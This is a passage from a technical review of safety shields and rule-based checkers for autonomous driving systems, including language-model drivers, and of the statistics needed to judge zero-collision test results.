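The same shield can check a language model or another kind of learned driver, because it needs only the proposed action and the state of the traffic. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule-based guard to TransFuser v6, a learned driver that is not a language model. The guard replaced unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. It raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%.

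When a shield vetoes an action, a value-based reinforcement learning agent can fall back on the action with the next-highest value. A language model provides no such values, so the shield has to substitute an action itself, request a ranked list of actions in advance, or ask the model again.

Putting the rules in the prompt does not replace a checker. The prompts in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) included the time to collision in each lane and a rule to speed up only if that time was clearly above 3 seconds. The models often had higher success rates than learned policies, but they drove very slowly and almost never changed lanes. The fastest configuration had the lowest success rate.

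### Propose, check and ask again

A simple checker for the five highway actions works in five steps:

1. It looks for an action in the answer and rejects the answer if it finds none or more than one.
2. It rejects an action that is not on the list or is impossible in the current lane.
3. It measures the gaps in the lane the ego vehicle would occupy.
4. It computes the time to collision with the cars in that lane.
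5. It passes a safe action to the controller. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action or returns the reason for the rejection to the model and asks again.

Suppose the checker in the highway scene requires gaps of at least 20 metres and a time to collision of at least 2 seconds. The model proposes "left" because the lorry ahead is slow. The proposal passes every test except the one for the gap behind, which is only 15 metres, so the checker rejects it and reports the short gap. The model then proposes "slower".

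*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives realistic times for these steps. Checking one proposed path took a median of 12 milliseconds, while a request to Claude Opus 5 took 4.7 seconds. If traffic keeps moving while the model answers, the exchange goes like this:

| Time | Event | Gap to lorry | Car in the left lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The program describes the scene | 40 m | 15 m behind |
| 4.7 s | The model answers "left" and the checker rejects it | 26 m | Alongside |
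| 6.7 s | The gap reaches the limit and a fallback brakes to the lorry's speed | 20 m | 8 m ahead |
| 9.4 s | The model answers "slower" | 19 m | 29 m ahead |

By the time the language model gives its second answer, the fallback has already slowed the car. The faster car that caused the rejection has also gone past, so the checker would now accept "left" if nobody else is coming. Asking the model again can help when a decision isn't urgent, such as how to get around a parked lorry, but in moving traffic the car needs a safe action to carry out while it waits.

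Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, avoid the second query to the language model by asking it for a ranked list of actions. Each entry pairs a speed action with a lane action, such as stopping in the current lane. A fixed table translates the pair into temporal logic, and the program adds formal traffic rules. It then computes the region the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying both and avoiding the predicted positions of other cars. If the region is empty at any time step, the program tries the next pair. If no pair passes, or the model answers too late or with nonsense, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

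The computed region is slightly larger than the true one, so a drivable path may not exist even if the region never becomes empty. As with other shields that use set-based prediction, the guarantee also depends on the predictions for other road users.

### The first highway studies

DiLu used a language model to drive, without a checker. With 40 stored examples of good decisions, it drove for 30 seconds without a collision in 70% of tests, compared with 69% for a reinforcement learning policy trained for 600,000 episodes. Without examples, it never completed a drive. After a crash, DiLu reviewed its decisions and stored a corrected version, which could improve later drives but not stop an unsafe action. Wen and colleagues used only ten test scenarios per setting, so the 70% is a rough figure.

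In Sha, Mu and colleagues' *LanguageMPC* (2023), GPT-3.5 adjusted a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short path by minimising a cost function. GPT-3.5 chose which vehicles the controller should consider and how much weight to give to safety, smoothness and progress. Safety was one of several terms in the cost function, so nothing in the design could veto an action.

The SUMO tests covered five kinds of scenario with 25 scenes each. The results table lists three collisions for the combined system, 13 for the controller alone, and 25 to 31 for each of four learned policies. The combined system's three collisions all happened when slow vehicles suddenly appeared ahead, although Sha and colleagues write that there were none. At intersections without signals, the combined system averaged 42 seconds, compared with 31 for the controller alone.

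Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, used a model predictive controller to check GPT-4's decisions in highway-env. GPT-4 chose a target lane, and the controller looked for a path there that avoided every predicted position of the other cars. If it found none, the program prompted GPT-4 to reconsider. If no lane worked, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

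| Version | Collisions | Successful lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 100% |
| Without the braking fallback | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Without the rule check on the model's decisions | 0% | 92.3% |
| DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model driver | 47.1% | 41.2% |

The study reports 17 episodes, but the percentages for the two reduced versions fit only a sample of 13. If that was the sample, the version without the fallback had three crashes in 13 episodes, compared with none in 17 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The fallback ignored the car behind, which was reasonable only because the ego vehicle was usually faster than the other traffic. Wang and colleagues did not test the system without the controller's path check.

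### Driving models with and without a checker

*SafeAuto* (2025) turns rules from the California Driver Handbook into logical formulas and uses them to check the actions that a driving model proposes. Each formula has a weight, so a rule can have exceptions. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the movements of other road users. It detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and applies rules such as "if a cyclist is approaching in front, slow down or stop". It also uses the previous four time steps to infer dangers that a single image does not show. If the proposed action breaks a rule, GPT-4o writes a short explanation, and the program prompts the driving model again.

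They tested three driving models on scenes from real accidents. These are the shares of answers that GPT-4o judged would lead to an accident:

| Driving model | No checker | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.1% | 56.1% | 35.6% |
| Dolphins | 89.3% | 67.2% | 32.5% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% | 50.0% | 43.1% |

The test involved no driving, so the percentages are judgements about written answers. GPT-4o judged these answers and also wrote the explanations that produced the second answers, so it may have been lenient. But with Qwen-3 as the judge, the drop for DriveLM was even larger, from 81.3% to 32.8%.

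Zhang and colleagues also used DriveLM to compare the actions a checker can take after it finds a violation. The task score measures the quality of the answers.

| Response to a violation | Accident rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 42.4 |
| Force a cautious action, such as stopping | 28.7% | 38.2 |
| Take the model's highest-rated permitted action | 40.3% | 51.2 |
| Explain the violation and ask again | 35.6% | 52.2 |

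The third response is an action mask. Asking the model again did better than the mask on both measures, probably because the explanation also gave the model information about the scene. Forcing a cautious action prevented more accidents than either but made the driving worse. GuardAD's published procedure does not check the model's second answer, so the model can repeat the violation.

The program queried the language model again only after a violation, so the retries raised DriveLM's average answer time modestly, from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds on a server with eight data-centre processors.

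In CARLA, GuardAD increased DriveLM's share of completed routes from 8.5% to 12.3%. The checker could correct some bad decisions, but DriveLM still drove poorly. In a laboratory test with a pedestrian running into the lane, DriveLM failed to stop in time in 13 of 20 trials without GuardAD and in 8 with it. The human driver had 7 collisions. These differences could be due to chance. The models also only answered questions about recordings of the human's drives.

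Two smaller comparisons also favour checking. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated dense traffic in which language models drove all 22 cars. There were no collisions with the full safety layer, 84 with a softer version and 7,848 with a minimal one. The last figure must count the same contacts many times, and each version ran only once. *SafePath* (2025) uses a statistical test instead of rules to discard risky paths proposed by a language model. It reduced the average collision rate over the next one to three seconds from 0.20% to 0.13%.

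### A language model that handles the vetoes

AutoAgent0 reverses the usual arrangement by using a language model only as a fallback. A conventional learned driver, SparseDriveV2, proposes paths, and a rule-based checker tests them. If the checker rejects every path, a vision-language model chooses one of 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The program works out the details of the manoeuvre and checks the resulting path. If that path fails, the model receives the reason and chooses again.

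The checker checks for collisions with vehicles over the next 1.5 seconds and with pedestrians over the next 3 seconds. If the ego vehicle needs longer than that to stop, the check extends to half a second beyond the vehicle's stopping time. The checker also scores how well each path stays on the road and makes progress.

The tests used Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual hazards such as crossing animals and blocked lanes:

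| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route | Recoveries triggered per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | n/a |
| With checker | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not reported |
| With checker and better scene data | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With language-model recovery as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

The checker alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it could only brake. Adding the language model got the car moving again, which raised the success rate by nine points and cut the number of times the checker rejected every path by more than half. It also nearly tripled the collisions, since passing an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it.

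Another comparison in *AutoAgent0* tests whether giving the model the reason for a rejection helps. Both versions could ask the model up to three times. Repeating the same question gave a success rate of 77.3%. Adding the reason raised it to 83.4%, but collisions also rose, from 0.125 to 0.145 per route. The version with feedback also removed the rejected type of manoeuvre from the list, so part of the gain may come from forcing the model to try something else.

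A version that braked according to RSS reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% on 160 of the routes. The program braked only if braking scored higher than the learned driver's path, so this was not a fair test of RSS as a shield. In one case with crossing animals, braking scored lower and the car hit them.

### When the description is wrong

If the sensors miss a car 15 metres behind in the left lane, the description given to the language model omits it, and the model may propose "left". A checker that uses the same list of cars finds the lane empty and allows the move. Asking the model again would not help, because the description would still omit the car.

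This may explain many of the accidents that GuardAD could not prevent. For DriveLM, GuardAD reduced accidents from broken traffic rules by 74% and those from road users who appeared or moved suddenly by 66%. Accidents in a mixed category that includes wrongly identified objects and misread answers fell by only 30%. Attacks on the driving model raised the accident rate with GuardAD from 36% to 51–53%.

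A checker with its own detector is less likely to share the driving model's errors. AutoAgent0 uses a separate detector and compares its results with lidar, a laser sensor. When it used the simulator's true positions instead, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. One optional feature makes the checker less independent. If the sensors disagree about an object, a vision-language model can classify it as absent and remove it from the checker's list.

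Writing the rule itself is easier. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, point out that a collision check only needs to test whether two vehicles would overlap. Their system applies this rule directly, but it needs a learned component to estimate the vehicles' positions from camera images.

Language models can also invent hazards or leave out where things are, as *SafeCoop* (2025) notes. If the checker took its hazards from the model's text, an invented one would lead to needless braking. The model's explanation is not a reliable basis for a check either, because a driving model's plan may not depend on the reasoning it writes down, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). The checker should therefore test the action rather than the explanation.

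### Slow and repeated answers

DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds per decision. In the AutoAgent0 tests, the median was 4.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that ran locally. A car at 25 m/s covers 110 metres in 4.4 seconds. The CARLA simulation was paused during AutoAgent0's recovery requests, so the collision figures do not include the effect of this delay.

One remedy is to let a fast controller drive between the language model's answers, as in LanguageMPC. Another is to call the model less often. *REINS* (2026) stores driving rules and calls the model only when none fits the scene. The model then proposes a new rule, which the program can reject. If no other rule applies, the program alerts a human and takes the action with the longest minimum time to collision.

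A model may also keep proposing actions that fail. In one AutoAgent0 drive, Qwen3.5-9B switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back to creeping. It kept misjudging how the vehicle blocking its path was moving, and the drive ended with a collision and a time-out. Facing the same blockage, Opus 5 backed up after its first attempts failed and then passed on the right.

The simplest protection is to forbid the rejected action in the next prompt. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this in its prompts when the model reconsiders a decision that led to a crash. With five actions, the model runs out of options after at most five rejections. But five answers at 4.7 seconds each would take over 23 seconds, so the program also needs a time limit and a fallback. AutoAgent0 brakes when its attempts run out, without checking that braking is safe.

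SARAD also shows that a checker can itself be a learned component. It uses a small language model to predict whether an action will cause a collision and applies fixed rules, such as emergency braking, only if the predicted risk is high. Wu and colleagues trained this model on the last three time steps before each simulated crash, when it may already be too late to brake.

### Traffic rules translated by a language model

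Checkers need traffic law in a form a computer can test. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT models to translate German traffic law and the Vienna Convention into a temporal logic with time limits. This saves experts work, but a small translation error can change what the checker permits.

SafeAuto's example of a formula for stop signs shows how easily this can happen:

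stop sign → stop or decelerate and not pull over

"And" usually binds more tightly than "or", so the ban on pulling over applies only to a car that decelerates. With brackets around "stop or decelerate", the ban would also apply to a car that stops. A car that slows down and rolls past the sign satisfies the formula under either reading, although the law requires a full stop.

Rules written in temporal logic are also easy to get wrong. "Always stopped" keeps the car at the line forever, so an engineer would soon notice the mistake. "Eventually stopped" accepts a car that stops after the line. This mistake causes no vetoes, so the checker appears to be working. To find it, the engineer has to test whether the checker rejects drives that are known to break the law.

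## What a result of zero collisions proves

A shield can also appear to work because the test was too short, or its traffic too gentle, to produce a crash.

### The bound for a clean test

Suppose the true chance of a collision in one run is p, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row stay free of collisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make a clean test even less likely, so 100 clean runs rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For any number of runs, the bound is the p that solves

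(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean runs | True rate may be as high as | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* used 100 drives per condition as its standard test. Kochdumper and colleagues used 2,000 scenarios, and Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, aiming for a collision risk below 0.01% per crossing. Bouton and colleagues' result of zero collisions is compatible with up to three times that risk, and confirming the limit would take about 30,000 collision-free runs.

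The 30,000 runs are enough only if none of them has a collision. A shield with a true risk of 0.005%, half the permitted level, would achieve that only 22% of the time. If one collision occurs, the researchers need about 47,000 runs to confirm the same limit, and if two occur, they need about 63,000.

The runs must also be independent. If a policy makes no random choices and the traffic repeats exactly, ten runs of the same scenario all end the same way and count as only one.

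### Comparing small counts

Suppose one version of a policy crashes once and another crashes five times, in 400 runs each, much like the counts in the merging tests by Li and colleagues. If both versions have the same true collision rate, each of the six collisions is equally likely to come from either version. The collisions would then split five to one, or more unevenly, 22% of the time. Only a split of six to zero, which has a 3% chance, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers need about 4,700 runs of each version.

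Starting both versions in identical traffic provides more information from the same number of runs, as Cao and colleagues did in comparing their learned safeguard with rule-based ones. Runs in which both versions crash then drop out of the comparison. In their first comparison, the safeguards had 61 and 54 collisions. If 50 of the starting situations led to a crash with both, the remaining collisions would split 11 to 4. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, compared with about 58% for a split of 61 to 54. Cao and colleagues published only the totals, so readers cannot make this calculation.

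The later comparisons strengthen the case for the learned safeguard. With a driving policy that also changes lanes by itself, the rule-based safeguard had 106 collisions and the learned one had 78. Over all three comparisons, the totals are 233 and 175. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 200 experiments. (One count of 66 does not match the collision rate printed below it, which implies 59. Using 59 changes the probability to about one in 80.) The learned safeguard therefore probably prevents some collisions in this simulator.

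### Why one trained policy is not enough

More test runs cannot make up for too few training runs. A number called the seed determines the random initial network weights and the random exploration during training, so two seeds can produce policies of very different quality. Among Zoon's policies that learned only from executed actions, the collision rate without a shield varied by more than its average.

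Suppose a method produces a safe policy in four trainings out of five, and otherwise one that crashes in 10% of its drives. A researcher who trains once has an 80% chance of getting a safe policy. A million test drives would then confirm that this policy is safe, but would reveal nothing about the one training in five that goes wrong. The calculation for clean runs also works for clean trainings. If five trained policies all pass, up to 45% of trainings could still produce a bad one. With ten, the figure is 26%. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for such small numbers.)

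The researchers in the 2026 highway study do not state whether they trained a new policy for each of their ten "independent runs" of 100 drives. If they did not, the thousand drives measure only one policy, although they measure it very well.

The training seed has less effect on collisions if the shield's guarantee holds, because the shield then blocks unsafe actions from any policy. The random driver that Bouton and colleagues tested is a useful check on this, but random actions seldom keep moving the car towards the same danger for long. A policy trained for speed may learn to exploit a gap in the shield's rules.

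### Which collisions count

The 2026 highway study ends a drive when CARLA's collision sensor registers a contact, whoever caused it. Studies with recorded traffic usually count only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. This difference in definition can determine whether a result is zero. Suppose that a shielded car never hits anyone in 1,000 drives, but in eight of them another car hits it from behind after it brakes hard. The collision rate is 0.8% if all contacts count, but 0% if only those the ego vehicle caused do. Researchers should report both rates, along with how hard the ego vehicle braked before each rear impact.

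Time-outs reduce the evidence. If 700 of 1,000 runs end with the car still waiting at the stop line, only 300 test the crossing. With no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate per crossing is 1%, not 0.3%.

Isele and colleagues recorded time-outs separately from collisions, and time-outs became more common as their distance-seeking network trained. The network had 20 seconds to complete its turn, but the clock started only when the shield first predicted that a safe action was possible. This makes the comparison between policies fair, since every run contains at least one chance to go, but it also leaves out the time the shield keeps the car waiting before then.

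Discarded runs are harder to notice. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff removed city scenarios that began in an unsafe state, while Wang and Althoff kept such cases and reported them as a separate 18%. Removing them is consistent with the proofs, which require a safe start, but on a real street another car may pull out of a driveway just ahead and create an unsafe state. If researchers drop 100 of 1,000 scenarios and a tenth of those would have ended in a crash, the collision rate over all 1,000 is 1%, even if the other 900 have no collisions.

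### What the test traffic allows

The bound from n clean runs applies only to the kind of traffic in those runs. In the 2026 highway study, the ordinary per-action shield avoided collisions in 100% of drives on two lanes, but in only 38% when other cars could force their way in. More drives without such cars would not have revealed this weakness.

Simulated traffic that follows the shield's own model is the easiest test, because nothing happens outside that model. The simulation by Bouton and colleagues was close to this kind of test. Cars replayed from recordings move as real drivers did but cannot react to the ego vehicle.

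Simulator settings can also hide crashes, as SUMO's defaults can at intersections. The distances that Isele and colleagues measured in SUMO are better evidence than their count of zero collisions, because the closest pass of 4 metres does not depend on how the simulator defines a collision. The researchers also measured how long other cars braked, which shows how much those cars helped avoid a crash.

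Exact positions remove another source of error. The table shows what the main studies did on each of these points.

| Study | Test runs | Collisions counted | Time-outs and unsafe starts | Other traffic | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | 10,000 | With the car or pedestrian | Average crossing time reported | Nearly the same model as the shield's | Exact, routes known |
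| Isele and colleagues | 1,000, after 20,000 in training | All recorded by the simulator | Time-outs separate, initial wait excluded | Reacts, not adversarial | Cars within 100 m |
| Cao and colleagues | 15,000 per safeguard and policy | All, including from behind | A drive ends after 30 s | Reacts, deliberately aggressive | Cars within 100 m, noise allowed for |
| Wang and Althoff, random actions | 2,816 | Caused by the ego vehicle; others separate | Both reported | Recorded, cannot react | From recordings |
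| Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff | About 1,500 | Caused by the ego vehicle | Unsafe starts removed | Recorded, no pedestrians or cyclists | From recordings |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* | 100 per condition, some repeated ten times | Any contact | A drive ends after 40 s | Ordinary, then with forced cut-ins | Exact |

None of these tests combines many runs, a learned policy, and traffic that reacts and is sometimes hostile. Cao and colleagues come closest, but they tested their safeguards on conventional driver models rather than a learned policy.

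### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing actively searches for crashes. The driving system stays fixed while a learning algorithm controls its surroundings. The algorithm gets the highest reward when it causes a failure through events that are as likely as possible.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used this method on a car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the algorithm chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Its rewards were:

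- 0 if the car hit the pedestrian or came too close.
- −10,000, and another −1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian, if time ran out without a failure.
- At every other step, a deduction for how unusual the chosen events were.

The distance penalty guides the search because a near miss scores better than a wide one. The deduction for each sensor error is its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. A crash that takes one error of three standard deviations loses 3 points, while one that takes six errors of two standard deviations each loses 12. The search therefore favours the single large error, which is also the more likely cause.

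The method only has to reset the simulator, advance it one step and check for a failure, so engineers can apply it to a policy and its shield together without analysing either.

A plain search often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided, and finds the same crash repeatedly. To exclude unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had violated the response RSS requires for more than a set share of the time steps. They trained one adversary with this rule and one without, and sampled 1,000 sequences of events from each. Without the rule, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the rule, the car had responded improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time steps. In one of these, sensor errors kept the car from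 stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead.

To keep the search from repeating similar crashes, they added a reward for paths that differed from those of earlier failures. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the plain search had mostly found a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped.

The car in these tests followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the results do not show how a learned policy would fare. If a shield itself enforces RSS and has perfect sensors, it always gives the response the RSS rule requires, so the search would discard every crash, including those that happen because the assumed braking rates are wrong. ScenePilot, the 2026 scenario generator, avoids this problem by using physical limits instead of RSS distances.

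A search that finds no crash does not bound the collision rate, because its runs are neither independent nor typical of ordinary traffic. If the search does find a crash, engineers have a specific fault to repair.

### Making rare events common and weighting them back

Accelerated testing also makes dangerous events more frequent, but it keeps track of how much more frequent they are. Each crash then counts in proportion to how likely its circumstances are in real traffic:

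estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that ended in a crash.

Here N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the circumstances x in natural traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the test.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 1,000 natural drives but in half of the simulator's drives. Each crash after a cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 10 of 1,000 simulated drives end in such a crash, the estimated natural rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need 100,000 drives to produce two such crashes on average.

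The weights can also make an estimate sensitive to a single crash. A crash in a test drive without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a crash in a drive with one. One such crash would raise the estimated rate a hundredfold.

Cao and colleagues used this method on their highway safeguards. The table compares two driving policies, each with a rule-based and a learned safeguard that could brake and change lanes.

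| Driving policy | Safeguard | Collisions in 15,000 aggressive drives | Collisions per million km after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Rule-based | 66 | 4.1 |
| Stays in its lane | Learned | 43 | 2.4 |
| Changes lanes | Rule-based | 106 | 2.2 |
| Changes lanes | Learned | 78 | 1.4 |

The policy that changes lanes had more collisions in aggressive traffic but fewer after weighting, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its choice of emptier lanes. A stress test without weighting can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order. But the weighted rates have no published margins of error and depend on how well the model of natural driving describes rare manoeuvres.

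The 2026 highway study also calls its forced cut-ins "accelerated testing." The researchers did not reweight the results to match real traffic, so the 38% measures performance under attack and does not estimate performance on any real road.

### From runs to kilometres

Comparing a simulated result with human driving requires converting it to distance. On three lanes in ordinary traffic, the eleven-network car in the 2026 highway study had no collisions at an average speed of 7.34 m/s. A 40-second drive at that speed covers 294 metres, so 1,000 drives cover 294 km. Dividing 3 by this distance gives an upper bound on the collision rate of one every 98 km.

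In the United States, NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, or one every 533,000 miles (858,000 km). Many crashes involve several vehicles, so any one vehicle is in a crash more often than that. The US National Safety Council lists 10.9 million vehicles in these crashes, or one for every 484,000 km driven. Its own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or one every 228,000 km.

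The simulated car may collide much less often than once every 98 km, but the test cannot show this. To show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is no higher than the police-reported rate, the car would have to drive about 1.45 million km without a collision, or roughly 5 million drives of this length.

The weighted rates from Cao and colleagues, 1.4 to 8.0 collisions per million km across all their tests, are in the same range as the US figures for human drivers, 2.1 for police-reported crashes and 4.4 for all crashes. But the US figures cover every type of road and weather, while the simulation covered only a highway. The comparison is closer when people drive the same scenarios, as ten people did in the 2026 highway study, using a motion simulator connected to CARLA. They drove fairly fast, but how safely they drove varied with traffic density.

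At intersections, collision risk per kilometre is better calculated from how often the manoeuvre occurs. Dividing by the manoeuvre's length would be misleading, because a car spends most of its journey elsewhere. If a city route includes one unsignalled left turn every 2 km, a risk of 0.03% per turn amounts to one collision about every 6,700 km from these turns alone.

Deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes far longer tests. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A news article on the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate has since fallen to 1.02 for the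 first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, the requirement rises to 294 million miles. A simulator can cover such distances, but the result depends on how realistic its traffic is.

### What a credible report should state

A report of a test without collisions should give at least the following:

- The number of independent runs, the total distance, and the 95% upper bound on the collision rate.
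- The number of separately trained policies, with the result for each.
- The definition of a collision, and a separate count of those that other road users caused.
- The number of runs that timed out, that the car abandoned, or that the researchers discarded, with the reasons.
- How the other cars choose their movements, whether they can react to the ego vehicle, and whether the shield assumes the same behaviour.
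- The simulator's collision settings and the sensor errors in the test.
- The results of the same policy without the shield, and of the shielded policy in traffic that breaks the shield's assumptions.
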